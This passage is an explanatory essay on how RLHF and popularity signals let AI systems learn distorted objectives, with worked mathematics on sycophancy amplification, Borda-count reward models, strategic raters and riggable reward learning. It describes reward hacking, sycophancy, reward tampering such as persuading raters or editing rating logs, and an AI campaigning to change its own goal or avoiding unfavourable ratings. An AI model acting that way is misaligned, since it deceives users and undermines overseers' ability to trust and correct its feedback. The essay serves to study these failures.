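# How manipulable feedback and popularity signals distort the objectives AI systems learn

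## How a learning system gets its objective from feedback

Many AI systems, including chatbots and recommendation feeds, learn what to aim for from people's recorded responses, such as ratings, clicks, votes and emoji. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained versions of Meta's chatbot to collect heart reactions. The share of replies containing the word "bye" rose from 0.72% in the ordinary version to 2.8% in the one they trained hardest. Users often leave a heart at the end of a pleasant chat, so the training rewarded farewells. In some conversations the chatbot said goodbye at every turn while the user typed gibberish.

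Hearts were a *proxy* here, a measurable quantity that developers optimise in place of the *intended objective*. The intended objective is what designers or users want from the system, whether or not anyone can measure it. The surplus goodbyes are a mild case of *reward hacking*, which means scoring highly on the proxy in ways that do not serve the intended objective. A heart is one kind of *feedback signal*, which is any recorded human response that developers use to train, select or rank a system. A *popularity signal* is a feedback signal that counts how many people liked, shared, viewed or voted for something.

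### From a rating to a trained model

The standard method for turning human judgments into a chatbot's behaviour is *reinforcement learning from human feedback*, or RLHF. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) describes three stages. Developers take a language model that has already learned to predict text and fine-tune it on good answers people have written. They then ask people to compare the model's answers, and fit a *reward model*, a second model that learns to predict those judgments. Finally, they adjust the chatbot's *policy*, the rule by which it chooses its outputs, so that the reward model scores its answers highly.

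Comparisons are popular because people find it easier to pick the better of two answers than to write an ideal one. Using a reward model avoids the cost of having people rate every response. The last stage of training generates more responses than any group of raters could keep up with, as Wang, Liu and Blanchet (2026) point out in *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*.

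Liu and colleagues take their running example from PRISM, a public dataset of human feedback. A user asks who the president of South Africa is. One model answers "Jacob Zuma", and another names Cyril Ramaphosa and advises checking a recent source. The rater prefers the second answer. The fitting stage receives the question, both answers and the rater's choice, but not the reason for it, which may have been that the name was correct or only that the reply was longer and more polite.

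To turn many such verdicts into scores, developers usually assume a model that Bradley and Terry published in 1952. Each answer has a hidden score *r*, and the chance that a rater prefers answer A to answer B depends only on the gap between their scores:

$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \sigma(r_A - r_B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

Here σ is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve that runs from 0 to 1. If A scores 2 and B scores 1, A wins about 73% of the time. A gap of 2 gives about 88%, and equal scores give 50%. Scores of 102 and 101 also give about 73%, so comparisons determine only the differences between scores, not their absolute levels.

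Fitting uses the formula in reverse, searching for the scores that make the raters' recorded choices most probable. If raters choose A over B in 73 of 100 comparisons, A's fitted score is about 1 higher than B's, whether they chose A for its accuracy or its flattery. Engineers usually build the reward model from a pretrained language model, replacing its final layer with one that outputs a single number, so it can score answers that no rater has seen.

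Reaction buttons need a slightly different training method because a user who taps a heart hasn't compared one reply with another. Han and colleagues labelled each reply 1 if it had received a heart and 0 otherwise, then trained a classifier to estimate the probability of a heart. Only about one message in a thousand had a heart, so they raised the share of hearted examples to 10% in a training set of a million items. A 0 in such data can mean either that the user disliked the reply or that the user is one of the many who never use the button.

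With a reward model in hand, developers train the policy towards this objective:

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{x\sim\rho}\Big[\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x)}\,[\,r(x,y)\,] \;-\; \beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big)\Big]$$

The symbol *x* stands for a prompt from the training distribution ρ, *y* for a response, π for the policy in training and π_ref for the starting model, typically the fine-tuned model from the first stage. In words: make the average reward as high as possible, minus a charge for moving away from the starting model. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures that movement. It takes the responses that the new policy produces and averages the logarithm of how much more probable each has become. If the two policies behave identically, it is zero. The constant β sets the price of drift. (Notation varies: Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia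 (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, write β for the inverse, so a large β in their formulas means a weak penalty.)

This objective has an exact solution. The best policy multiplies each response's starting probability by e^(r/β), then rescales so that the probabilities add up to one. Suppose the starting model gives answer A 10% of the time and answer B 90%, and A's reward is one point higher. At β = 1, the best policy gives A about 23% of the time. Lowering β to 0.2 raises that to about 94%, even though the raters' preference hasn't changed.

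Liu and colleagues explain the penalty as protection against an imperfect reward model, whose weaknesses a policy can exploit if it drifts far enough from its starting point. Wang and colleagues add that training changes which responses the policy produces, so the reward model has to score text that is increasingly unlike the text it learned from. However, the penalty applies to moves towards better answers as well as moves towards flattering ones, and it cannot correct a reward that already favours the wrong answer close to the starting point. Wang and colleagues leave it out of their own training objective and adjust the reward instead.

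### The same signal as evidence and as target

Economists encountered the underlying problem in the 1970s. Central banks had begun setting targets for the money supply because certain measures of it had risen and fallen with incomes, and hence with inflation. Goodhart (1984), in *Problems of Monetary Management*, called Britain's experience after a 1971 change of policy "troublesome and at times unhappy". By 1975 many of these relationships had broken down. In *Goodhart's law* (2018), a reposted account, Goodhart recalls that the breakdowns seemed worst for the measures the authorities had chosen as targets.

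At a conference in Sydney, Charles Goodhart remarked that "any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse" once someone puts pressure on it "for control purposes". The Reserve Bank of Australia, which held the conference, lists his paper as the first to contain what became Goodhart's law. He meant the remark as an offhand joke and says it rested on limited observation, with no deeper analysis.

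The best-known version of Goodhart's law is "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". Goodhart credits this wording to Strathern, an anthropologist who wrote about audits of British universities in *'Improving ratings'* (1997). It makes a broader claim than Goodhart's own, and Davies argues in *goodhart as epistemologist* that it is too broad. A thermostat targets room temperature, which remains a good measure of what the thermostat controls. The number of smallpox infections remains a good measure of progress even when the goal is to eradicate the disease. Davies reads the warning as applying to proxies for the internal states of complex systems, which nobody can observe directly. A chatbot user's satisfaction fits that description rather well.

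The American psychologist Donald Campbell reached a similar conclusion at about the same time, from evaluating social programmes. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) quotes his law that the more an indicator counts in social decisions, the more "subject it will be to corruption pressures", and the more it will "distort and corrupt the social processes" it exists to monitor. Where officials judged police departments by the share of crimes they solved, officers could improve the figure by not recording complaints, which made it less reliable. The authorities could also do a separate harm, to the justice system itself, by giving a burglar a lighter sentence for confessing to old unsolved burglaries, including some he had probably not committed.

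Both laws depend on whether people read a number as evidence, without trying to change it, or select for it as a target. Campbell thought school tests could be good indicators of achievement under ordinary teaching. But in Texarkana, contractors whose pay depended on pupils' gains taught the answers to items on the final test.

Han and colleagues used their heart predictor both as evidence and as a training target. Across ten versions of the chatbot, none of which they had trained directly for hearts, its average score on a fixed set of prompts correlated at 0.95 with the change in heart reactions among live users. When they then trained for the score, hearts did go up. But a heart was not a reliable sign that a conversation had gone well, and a correlation between predicted and actual hearts could not have revealed that problem.

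Lambert, in *Over Optimization*, distinguishes this kind of failure from overfitting. An overfitted model has memorised its training examples and does badly on new ones by the same measure, whereas an over-optimised model improves by the measure while the measure diverges from what people wanted. Wang and colleagues cite a controlled experiment from 2023 in which Gao and colleagues used a stronger "gold" reward model to stand in for true quality. As training went on, the proxy score kept rising while the gold score rose and then fell. Wang and colleagues were still designing methods to counter this problem in 2026.

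Manheim and Garrabrant distinguish four mechanisms that can pull a measure away from a goal:

- *Regressional*: selecting for a noisy score also selects for lucky errors. If quality and error are independent, bell-shaped and equally variable, an answer that scores four points above average is on average only two points better.
- *Extremal*: strong selection reaches cases unlike any on which the measure was known to work.
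- *Causal*: acting on the system changes how the measure relates to the goal. The crudest example is a teacher who alters the grades.
- *Adversarial*: someone with other goals exploits the measure.

Nobody has to cheat for the regressional and extremal mechanisms to operate. This is why honest feedback gives only partial protection.

### Three routes to distortion

For AI systems it helps to ask who does the distorting: honest raters, outsiders with an interest in the result, or the system itself.

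Raters can distort what a system learns even when they report their preferences accurately. If they slightly prefer answers that agree with them to answers that correct them, the reward model scores agreement higher and training produces more of it. The result is *sycophancy*, telling people what they want to hear at the cost of accuracy or their interests. Screening out trolls and bots does not solve this problem, because sincere raters can have the same bias. Shapira and colleagues attribute the bias to the comparison data, arguing that optimisation can amplify a bias in the reward but does not create one. They also derive the condition under which agreement with false beliefs grows.

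Outsiders can falsify the signal. A *strategic rater* reports a false preference to steer what the system learns, and a group can do the same with coordinated or paid votes. If Campbell's law holds here, such pressure will grow with the stakes. Han and colleagues describe feedback from real users as "occasionally adversarial", but they left adversarial examples in their training data and relied on a separate safety reward to contain the effect. Hennessy and Goodhart (2023), in *Goodhart's Law and Machine Learning*, analyse a closely related problem, in which the training data is clean but people later spend money or effort to alter the information about them that a prediction model uses. False feedback enters the training data, so it can change how the system treats people who had no part in the deception.

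The system can also change the process that produces its feedback, including the people who give it, in order to score higher. This is called *reward tampering*. For example, the system might persuade raters that a wrong answer is right, or edit the log that stores their scores. A needless "bye" is not reward tampering, because it exploits a habit that users already had. Tampering is harder to detect by asking people again, since raters whose opinions have been changed will sincerely repeat their new opinions.

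A thumbs-up can look the same in a database whether it came from a flattered user, was paid for, or came from a user whom the system had convinced of something false. Telling these cases apart requires information beyond the thumbs-up itself, such as a fact-check or a record of who voted and when.

### Where a signal enters

A feedback signal can affect an AI system at four points:

- *Choice of training data.* Developers can keep the posts or answers that people upvoted and discard the rest, so that the model learns to imitate what was popular.
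- *Reward.* The signal, or a reward model that predicts it, supplies the score that training maximises.
- *Choice of which version to release.* Han and colleagues propose using predicted hearts to block any new version that would earn fewer of them.
- *Public ranking.* Leaderboards can rank models by people's votes between pairs of answers. Liu and colleagues note that these arena-style comparisons share the structure of the data behind reward models. A ranking changes no model by itself, but it gives developers a reason to train for whatever wins votes.

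The points of entry differ a good deal in how strongly they optimize for a score. Picking one of ten finished versions selects only weakly for it, whereas Han and colleagues trained against theirs for on the order of 10,000 steps. The points of entry also overlap. At each step, their method drew four candidate replies and updated the model on the selected one, so the reward affected the model by determining which replies it trained on.

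Using one score at several points can hide its flaws. The version of Meta's chatbot with the most goodbyes also had the highest predicted heart score, so it would have passed a release check based only on that score. Han and colleagues recommend separate checks of helpfulness, factuality and safety alongside the score, because it mainly captures a positive tone.

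## What mathematics says about optimising biased or strategic ratings

A slight preference among raters can become near-universal behaviour in the trained model, even when every rater is honest. Differences between honest raters can also cause the wrong answer to rank first, and a few dishonest raters can sometimes determine which answer does. Mathematicians can prove each of these claims for idealised versions of RLHF, although real training differs from these in several ways.

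### How training amplifies a slight preference

For a single prompt, the best policy under the penalised training objective is

$$\pi^*(y) = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}}{Z}, \qquad Z=\sum_{y}\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}$$

where Z is the rescaling constant. To see why, take logarithms and rearrange, which gives r(y) = β log(π\*(y)/π_ref(y)) + β log Z. Substituting this for the reward in the training objective gives, for any policy π,

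$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[r]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})=\beta\log Z-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*)$$

The first term on the right is the same for every policy. KL divergence is never negative, and it is zero only when the two policies are identical. So π\* is the unique optimum.

With two answers, Z cancels and the result is easier to read as odds:

$$\frac{\pi^*(A)}{\pi^*(B)}=\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(A)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(B)}\times e^{(r_A-r_B)/\beta}$$

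Suppose A agrees with the user, B corrects the user, and raters prefer A 62% of the time. Under the Bradley–Terry model, that preference implies a score gap of about 0.5. If the starting model gives each answer half the time and β is 0.1, training multiplies the odds of A by e⁵, or about 148. A then makes up about 99.3% of outputs.

Training raises the raters' odds to the power 1/β. At β = 1, the model would give the agreeable answer 62% of the time, as often as the raters prefer it. At β = 0.1, training raises their odds to the tenth power. The table gives the final share of agreeable answers for the same score gap of 0.5.

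| β | Starting share 50% | Starting share 10% | Starting share 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 62% | 15% | 1.6% |
| 0.5 | 73% | 23% | 2.7% |
| 0.2 | 92% | 58% | 11% |
| 0.1 | 99.3% | 94% | 60% |

The same arithmetic makes RLHF useful. If 62% of raters preferred the accurate answer, that answer's probability would rise to 99.3%. Training turns a noisy majority into a consistent policy, whether or not the majority prefers the accurate answer.

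Real prompts have a huge number of possible answers, with different scores. Shapira and colleagues handle this by looking at prompts in which the user holds a false belief, and dividing the answers into those that endorse the belief and those that don't. Let *p* be the share of endorsing answers in the starting model. Let M₁ be the average of e^(r/β) among the endorsing answers, and M₀ the average among the rest. Then

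$$\text{change in agreement}=\frac{p\,(1-p)\,(M_1-M_0)}{Z}$$

Agreement with the false belief increases exactly when M₁ is larger than M₀. This is a special case of the paper's main theorem, which shows that training changes the average of any measurable behaviour by the covariance between that behaviour and e^(r/β) under the starting model, divided by Z. A behaviour therefore becomes more common if it is over-represented among high-scoring answers.

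The factor p(1 − p) is close to zero when the starting model almost never endorses the false belief. For mild optimisation, this supports Shapira and colleagues' conclusion that a model's confidence in the facts, whatever the user thinks, effectively eliminates the amplification. The conclusion does not hold in general. In the last row of the table, a model that began by agreeing 1% of the time ends up agreeing 60% of the time.

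Because M₁ and M₀ are averages of exponentials, a few very high scores can dominate them when β is small (strong optimisation). The strength of optimisation can therefore change the direction of the drift as well as its size. When optimisation is very weak, the drift depends only on each group's average reward. If the Bradley–Terry model describes the raters exactly, the gap between those averages equals the raters' average log-odds of preferring an endorsing answer to a correcting one.

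How often agreement wins does not determine the sign of that gap. Suppose all corrections have the same score, nine in ten endorsing answers beat a correction 62% of the time, and the tenth repeats a dangerous error and wins only once in 200 comparisons. Raters choose agreement in about 56% of all comparisons, yet its average reward is slightly lower than that of corrections, because the dangerous answers score so far below them. Extremely light training would make the model a little less agreeable. But at β = 0.1, training would suppress the dangerous answers and promote the other endorsing ones, raising agreement from 50% to about 99%. Shapira and colleagues construct an opposite case, in which rare but very high-scoring corrections eventually win.

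Developers can also apply a reward model without training the policy at all. In *best-of-N* sampling, they draw N answers from the starting model and return the one with the highest score. Shapira and colleagues prove that this changes the rate of agreement by

$$N\;\mathrm{Cov}\big(A,\;U^{N-1}\big)$$

where A is 1 for an endorsing answer and 0 otherwise, and U is the share of the starting model's answers that score no higher than the one in question. The proof assumes that no two candidates tie for the top score.

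Only the ranking of scores matters in this formula. If every endorsing answer scores above every correction, even by a thousandth of a point, the system returns a correction only when all N candidates are corrections. From a starting split of 50:50, agreement rises to 94% with four candidates and 99.6% with eight. Real score distributions overlap, so the rise would usually be slower.

Whether this leads to sycophancy in practice depends on how often reward models favour agreement. Shapira and colleagues tested three public reward models, with roughly 0.4 to 7 billion parameters, on factual questions where the user suggested a wrong answer or challenged the model's first reply. For each prompt, they generated 64 answers with the model told to support the user and 64 with it told to be accurate. The supportive answers had the higher average reward on about 30–40% of the prompts. Best-of-N sampling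 made the model more sycophantic as N grew on those prompts, and less sycophantic on the others.

The mechanism is real, but on most of the tested prompts optimisation pushed towards the truth. The 30–40% figure is also uncertain, because the two instructions may have produced differences in warmth or confidence as well as in agreement, and the experiment did not separate these. The figure may not apply to commercial developers, who often use much larger, private reward models.

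In the theory, the smallest correction that would stop agreement from growing is to subtract β log(M₁/M₀) from the reward of every endorsing answer whenever that number is positive. In the two-answer example this is 0.5, which exactly cancels the raters' preference and returns agreement to 50%. The correction would not remove sycophancy the starting model already had. It also requires a detector that can recognise when a user is mistaken and when an answer goes along with the mistake, and training against a faulty detector would invite new reward hacking. Shapira and colleagues leave testing the correction to future work.

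### How a reward model combines different people

The derivation above assumes that all raters share the same tastes. In practice, developers usually pool labels from many people, and the reward model has no record of who chose what. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, call this missing information *hidden context*. They imagine a chatbot that advises high school students on university applications. Most of its users come from well-off families and would rather not read about Pell Grants, which are US aid for low-income students. Training on their feedback teaches the chatbot to mention the grants less, which is slightly more convenient for most users but seriously harms the few who need the money.

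Their main theorem is that a reward model fitted with the Bradley–Terry formula ranks options in the same order as a *Borda count*, a voting method in which each voter gives an option one point for every option they rank below it. The result is exact if developers compare every pair of options equally often, collect unlimited data and can give each option any score.

The proof uses the fact that, at the best-fitting scores, each option's predicted win rate, averaged over its opponents, matches its win rate in the data. Raising an option's score raises its predicted win rate against every other option, so an option that wins more often overall must have a higher score. The share of comparisons an option wins is its Borda count, up to a change of scale.

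In one example, five raters rank three answers. Three rank them A, B, C and two rank them B, A, C. With 2 points for first place, 1 for second and 0 for last, A gets 8 points, B gets 7 and C gets none. A also wins 80% of its comparisons and B wins 70%, so A gets the highest fitted reward. In this case the result agrees with a simple majority, since three of the five raters prefer A to B.

Even when raters are honest, the Borda winner can also be an answer that most of them like less than another. In an example from Siththaranjan and colleagues, 60% of people value answer *a* at 10 and the rest value it at 0. Answer *b* has a value of 3 for 90% of people and 1 for the others, and everyone values answer *c* at 2. A majority prefers *a* to each alternative, and its average value is 6, compared with 2.8 for *b*. But *b* beats *c* 90% of the time, which gives *b* a higher Borda count than *a*.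 The reward model therefore ranks *b* first, and a policy that fully optimises the reward will give *b* to everyone.

*Distortion of AI Alignment* (2025) proposes measuring this kind of loss by *distortion*, which is the best achievable average utility divided by the trained policy's average utility. In the example, a system that always gives answer *b* has a distortion of about 2.1, even though all the ratings are honest.

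Better statistics cannot fully solve the problem, because comparisons do not record how strongly people prefer one answer to another. Suppose everyone values one answer at 0, while half of them value a second answer at 3 and the other half value it at −1. The second answer is better on average. If those values were 1 and −3 instead, it would be worse on average, but raters would split 50:50 in both cases. Siththaranjan and colleagues use this example to prove that no deterministic method can always recover the order of average utilities from comparisons alone. They also show that the fitted reward does rank options by average utility if the variation around each option's average is independent and follows the same distribution for every option.

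Hidden context can also come from the instructions raters receive. In Siththaranjan and colleagues' experiments, half the labels in a public dataset recorded which answer was more helpful and half recorded which was less harmful. A reward model trained only on the harmlessness labels preferred a harmful reply on 4% of prompts designed to get round a chatbot's safeguards, compared with 25% for a model trained on both sets. These results are from 2023 and involve older models, but the voting analysis does not depend on a model's size, and researchers still use it. An and Du (2026), in *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice*, describe preference training as an implicit voting rule, most notably a Borda count, even when its designers did not intend to choose one.

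### When raters misreport their preferences

A well-known weakness of Borda counts is that raters can change the winner by misreporting their preferences. Of the five raters above, the two who prefer B could falsely report the order B, C, A, placing A last instead of second. A's total would drop from 8 to 6, and B would win with 7. The false rankings would also give C 2 points.

The effect carries over to a fitted reward. Two out of five raters lied about a comparison that does not involve B, so raters still chose A over B in 60% of direct comparisons. But the lie reverses the order in the best-fitting Bradley–Terry scores, which now put B about 0.3 above A, equivalent to a predicted 58% win rate for B. If a policy starts with all three answers equally likely, penalised training at β = 0.1 makes B about 95% of its outputs.

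The trick requires some knowledge and coordination. If only one of the two lies, A and B tie at 7 points. If the other three retaliate by reporting A, C, B, A wins again with 6 points. But C then beats B by 5 points to 4, even though all five people consider C the worst answer.

Switching to a different voting rule would not remove the incentive to lie. In the 1970s Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite independently proved that this is a general problem. Their theorem concerns rules that take a ranking from each voter and return a single winner, without using chance. If voters may hold any ranking and at least three options can win, then one of two things must be true:

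- the rule is a dictatorship, in which one particular voter always gets their favourite among the options that can win, or
- in some situation, a voter can get a better result by submitting a false ranking.

A rule that never rewards lying is *strategyproof*. Such rules can exist when the theorem's conditions don't hold. Majority voting is strategyproof when there are only two options. Known structure in voters' preferences can also help. If the options lie along a line and each voter prefers those nearer to some ideal point, choosing the median ideal point gives nobody a reason to lie. The theorem also establishes only that some combination of votes lets a voter gain by lying, not how common such combinations are or how much the voter would gain.

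The reward model in RLHF pools comparisons, so a label on one pair can change the order of another. Limiting each comparison to two options therefore does not by itself make the ratings safe from manipulation.

Raters can also exaggerate. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the more consistently a person chooses one option over another, the stronger their preference is taken to be. Someone whose true scores for two options differ by 1 would choose the higher-scored one in 73% of repeated comparisons, but by choosing it 88% of the time they can appear to have a gap of 2. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026) analyses training that pools labels without regard to who supplied them. In its model, almost any rater whose labels carry weight gains by overstating their preferences, and gains more the more they overstate them, so there is no optimal amount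 of exaggeration.

The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem does not apply directly to RLHF, where reports can contain information about strength of preference and the final policy can be random. Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025) address this case in *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. In their model, each of *k* raters scores an answer by a weighted sum of its features, with weights that reflect the rater's tastes. Raters label a fixed set of comparisons and may answer as though they had different weights. They care about what the final policy does, and the developer wants to maximise their average utility.

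Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that two published methods for learning from diverse raters are not strategyproof. In their example for one of the methods, the first rater cares only about feature 1 and the second only about feature 2. Answer *a* has half a unit of each feature, while answer *b* has three-quarters of a unit of feature 1 and none of feature 2. If both raters are honest, the total utility is 1 for *a* and 0.75 for *b*, so the method picks *a*. But the first rater can pretend to dislike feature 2 as much as they like feature 1. The apparent total for *a* then drops to 0.5, while *b* stays at 0.75, so the method picks *b*. The liar's utility rises from 0.5 to 0.75, and the other rater's falls from 0.5 to zero.

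A single liar can do much more damage. Kleine Buening and colleagues describe a case in which one rater claims to love a feature that nobody, including the liar, cares about. One answer has a great deal of this feature and almost nothing of value. The method chooses that answer, and nearly all the achievable utility is lost. To succeed, the liar has to claim a preference as intense as those of all the other raters combined. This is a worst case, but a developer who pools ratings without limiting each person's influence has no built-in protection against it.

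Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that every strategyproof method, meaning one that gives people no reason to misreport their preferences, achieves at most 1/*k* of the best possible average utility in some cases, where *k* is the number of people giving feedback. Five people planning a meal could face such a case. Each has a different favourite dish, worth 1 to them and almost nothing to the others, and all five have the same second choice, which each values at nearly 1. Serving the second choice gives an average utility of nearly 1. Letting one person decide, whether always the same person or one chosen by lottery, is strategyproof but gives an average of about 0.2.

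The proof turns any RLHF method into a voting rule by treating each possible answer as a candidate. If the method is strategyproof, so is the voting rule. Gibbard's later extension of the theorem to rules that involve chance then implies that the rule is a dictatorship, a choice between two fixed candidates, or a lottery over rules of those kinds. With enough candidates, a rule restricted to fixed pairs will usually miss the compromise that everyone likes. Collecting more labels doesn't help, because the proof already allows for unlimited data.

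The factor of *k* is a worst-case limit. With 1,000 raters, the theorem implies that no strategyproof system can guarantee better than 1/1,000 in every case, but not that such a system would typically be 1,000 times worse.

Kleine Buening and colleagues avoid the impossibility result by assuming that the policy can adjust each feature independently of the others. Their method estimates each rater's weights separately, takes the median weight for each feature, and picks the policy that does best under the least favourable medians consistent with the data. Using medians limits the effect of exaggeration. If four raters give a feature a weight of 1 and a fifth reports −1,000, the average is about −199 but the median is still 1.

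Honesty is then approximately the best strategy. The upper bound on what a rater can gain by lying shrinks in proportion to 1/√*n*, where *n* is the number of comparisons per rater, so halving the bound takes four times as many comparisons from each rater. A user who gives a chatbot two or three thumbs-ups a year would supply far too little data. The method also depends on knowing which rater made each comparison, and someone with many accounts could count as many raters.

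Kleine Buening and colleagues also guarantee quality, concluding that the method approaches the best policy as raters and labels increase, but their proof relies on the median weight settling near the average. This fails when opinions are lopsided. Suppose 80% of users give information about grants a weight of −0.1 and the other 20% give it a weight of 1. The average is 0.12, which favours including the information, while the median is −0.1 however many people take part. Using the median limits the effect of extreme weights, which protects against people who falsely claim to care intensely but also leaves a minority who do care intensely with no influence on the result.

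### Where real training departs from the theorems

The amplification formula describes a policy that has fully optimised its reward. Developers usually train with an algorithm such as proximal policy optimisation, which limits the size of each update and, as Liu and colleagues explain, solves the penalised problem only approximately. A real model may therefore end up well below 99.3%. But incomplete training doesn't always reduce distortion. Shapira and colleagues acknowledge that a reward model fitted to limited data makes other errors, which a policy can exploit and which could change the predicted effect. The formula is therefore better at explaining the direction of a model's drift than at predicting its size.

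The results also assume a particular kind of noise. Under the Bradley–Terry model, if A beats B by half a point and B beats C by half a point, then A must beat C by a full point. Human choices often break this pattern, especially when a dataset mixes people with different tastes. Shapira and colleagues construct a four-answer example in which raters favour agreement by an average of 0.32 log-odds, yet the best-fitting scores disfavour it by 0.07. They also prove that this reversal cannot happen when the raters' bias is large enough compared with the error of the fit.

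The Borda result depends on comparing all pairs equally often. Developers generally compare answers that a model has produced, so common kinds of answer appear more often than rare ones. This can prevent some manipulation, because the two raters who preferred B in the five-person example could not have won by lying about C if raters had never seen it. But whoever chooses the comparisons can also influence the ranking without changing anyone's vote.

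The theorems assume that raters care about the final policy, which gives them a motive to rate strategically. A contractor labelling hundreds of answers for an hourly wage may care mainly about finishing. Political campaigners or companies whose products a chatbot might recommend have much stronger reasons to misreport. Ordinary users may distort the signal without acting strategically. Shapira and colleagues conjecture, but have not tested, that agreement bias is strongest when the person who wrote the prompt also rates the reply, because a user who holds a false belief will tend to prefer answers that share it. Thumbs-up buttons collect ratings from the same person who wrote the prompt.

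Perhaps the least realistic assumption is that raters have settled preferences to report. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* that people often have no opinion about the answers they are shown, or form one on the spot from available cues, particularly when the question concerns values. In two datasets, they found that raters' inconsistent responses were skewed in particular directions and so did not cancel out. When they removed the most inconsistent raters, the majority verdict on whether something was harmful changed for 18.6% of prompts. Average ratings moved by more than 13 points on a 100-point scale. If a label does not reflect a stable preference, it is hard to say whether it is honest, and strategyproofness loses much of its meaning.

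In these models, the system cannot influence even unstable preferences. The derivation of the optimal policy assumes that the reward *r* stays fixed as training changes the policy π. If a chatbot can change what its raters will like, then *r* depends on π. The term β log Z, which the proof treats as a constant, then also depends on π, so the formula for the optimum no longer follows.

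## What theory predicts when a system can influence its own feedback

If people's opinions set a system's objective and the system can change those opinions, it can score higher either by getting better at providing what people want or by leading them to want something easier to provide. The same choice arises when the system can alter records, such as a log of ratings.

Suppose a town asks an AI system to carry out one of two public projects, A or B, and residents' opinion determines which one is the goal. The system can earn 10 points if the goal is A but only 4 if it is B, because it is better at the work A involves. Most residents now favour B, but the system could win a majority over to A with a campaign that takes 1 point off its score. If the town sets the goal by polling residents after any campaign, the system earns 9 points by persuading them and 4 by leaving them alone. If the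 town instead uses the opinion residents held beforehand, the goal is B whatever the system does, and campaigning only lowers its score from 4 to 3.

The table adds the assumption that carrying out the wrong project earns nothing.

| Course of action | Score if A is the goal | Score if B is the goal | Score under a later poll | Score under earlier opinion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do B without persuading | 0 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
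| Do A without persuading | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Persuade, then do A | 9 | −1 | 9 | −1 |
| Persuade, then do B | −1 | 3 | −1 | 3 |

When the poll comes later, the system does best by running a persuasion campaign and then doing A. Doing A without the campaign would score one point more under either goal, but the system still campaigns because that changes which goal counts. It would do so as long as the campaign lowered the score by less than 6 points.

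### Riggable and influenceable learning

Armstrong, Leike and colleagues (2020), in *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online*, analyse systems that learn what to pursue while they are already pursuing it. In their model, a learning process looks at a complete history *h*, meaning everything the system did and observed, and gives each candidate objective *R* a probability. Averaging the candidates with those probabilities gives an expected objective, *e(h)*. The process is *unriggable* if, from any point in the interaction,

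$$\sum_{h} P(h\mid \pi)\,e(h)$$

is the same for every policy π the system might follow. Otherwise it is *riggable*, which means that the system's own actions can push, on average, which objective it ends up learning. The later poll is riggable because campaigning moves the expected objective from B to A.

A stricter condition is that the process be *uninfluenceable*. This requires the objective to depend only on the environment μ, the background facts that the system can discover but not change:

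$$P(R\mid h)=\sum_{\mu}P(R\mid \mu)\,P(\mu\mid h)$$

The system's actions can affect how much it learns about μ, and so how confident it becomes about the objective, but they cannot change which objective is correct.

Armstrong and colleagues illustrate the difference with a child who asks one parent whether to become a banker or a doctor and treats the answer as final. If the parents are certain to agree, the process is uninfluenceable, because asking either one reveals the same fact. If the child knows that the mother will say "banker" and the father "doctor", the process is riggable, because the child can choose the career by choosing whom to ask. If each parent is equally likely to give either answer, independently of the other, the process is unriggable but still influenceable. The chance of "banker" is 50% whichever parent the child asks, but when the parents disagree, the choice of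 parent decides the outcome.

Every uninfluenceable process is unriggable, but an unriggable process can still lead to bad behavior. Suppose a coin toss decides whether an agent plays white or black at chess, and the agent gets a point if its own side wins. Before the toss, it can choose to swap the objectives, so that it gets the point if its opponent wins. With or without the swap, the agent has a 50% chance of being rewarded for a white win and a 50% chance of being rewarded for a black win, so the process is unriggable. But losing on purpose is much easier than winning, so the agent's best policy is to swap the objectives and then lose.

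Armstrong and colleagues also prove a partial converse. If the set of possible environments is large enough, every unriggable process has an uninfluenceable counterpart with the same expected objective after every history, and therefore the same optimal behaviour. However, the counterpart's objectives can be peculiar. For the child whose parents answer independently, the objective when both say "banker" is one and a half times the banker reward minus half the doctor reward.

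Their result on riggable learning generalises the example of the wasted campaign. They say a policy *sacrifices reward with certainty* if some other policy is guaranteed to do better by every candidate objective. The best policy for an unriggable process never does this. A process is riggable if and only if some relabelling of its candidate objectives makes the best policy sacrifice reward with certainty. Relabelling changes which rewards the labels stand for but keeps the rules for learning the same. Riggable learning doesn't always produce this behaviour. For example, if A and B each earned 4 points, the town's system would gain nothing by campaigning.

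Armstrong and colleagues demonstrated such policies in small simulations. An agent on a grid could collect money, worth 10 under the banker objective, or a stethoscope, worth 1 under the doctor objective, and each move subtracted 0.1 from its score. The agent learned its objective by visiting a parent, and the mother's answer counted as correct. When the mother was certain to say "banker" and the father "doctor", the agent walked to the mother and back before taking the money. It scored 9.5, although going straight to the money would have scored 9.9 under the banker objective and would also have been better under the doctor objective. When both parents were certain to say "doctor", the agent visited neither, so its objective stayed an even mixture of the two. It took the money, which scored 4.9 under that mixture but −0.1 under the doctor objective, the correct one.

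The agent that asked no questions didn't need to persuade anyone. A chatbot with the same incentive might not ask for a rating when it expects a bad one. Armstrong and colleagues conclude that a learning process that people can modify while it runs is almost certainly riggable. This is a serious problem because developers usually want to be able to correct a system after release.

### Paths from actions to reward

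A causal diagram can help locate the source of such incentives. Each arrow in it shows that one thing can affect another. For a chatbot, one chain runs from its reply to the user's understanding, then to the rating, and then to the reward. Another runs from the reply to the user's opinion of the chatbot, then to the same rating.

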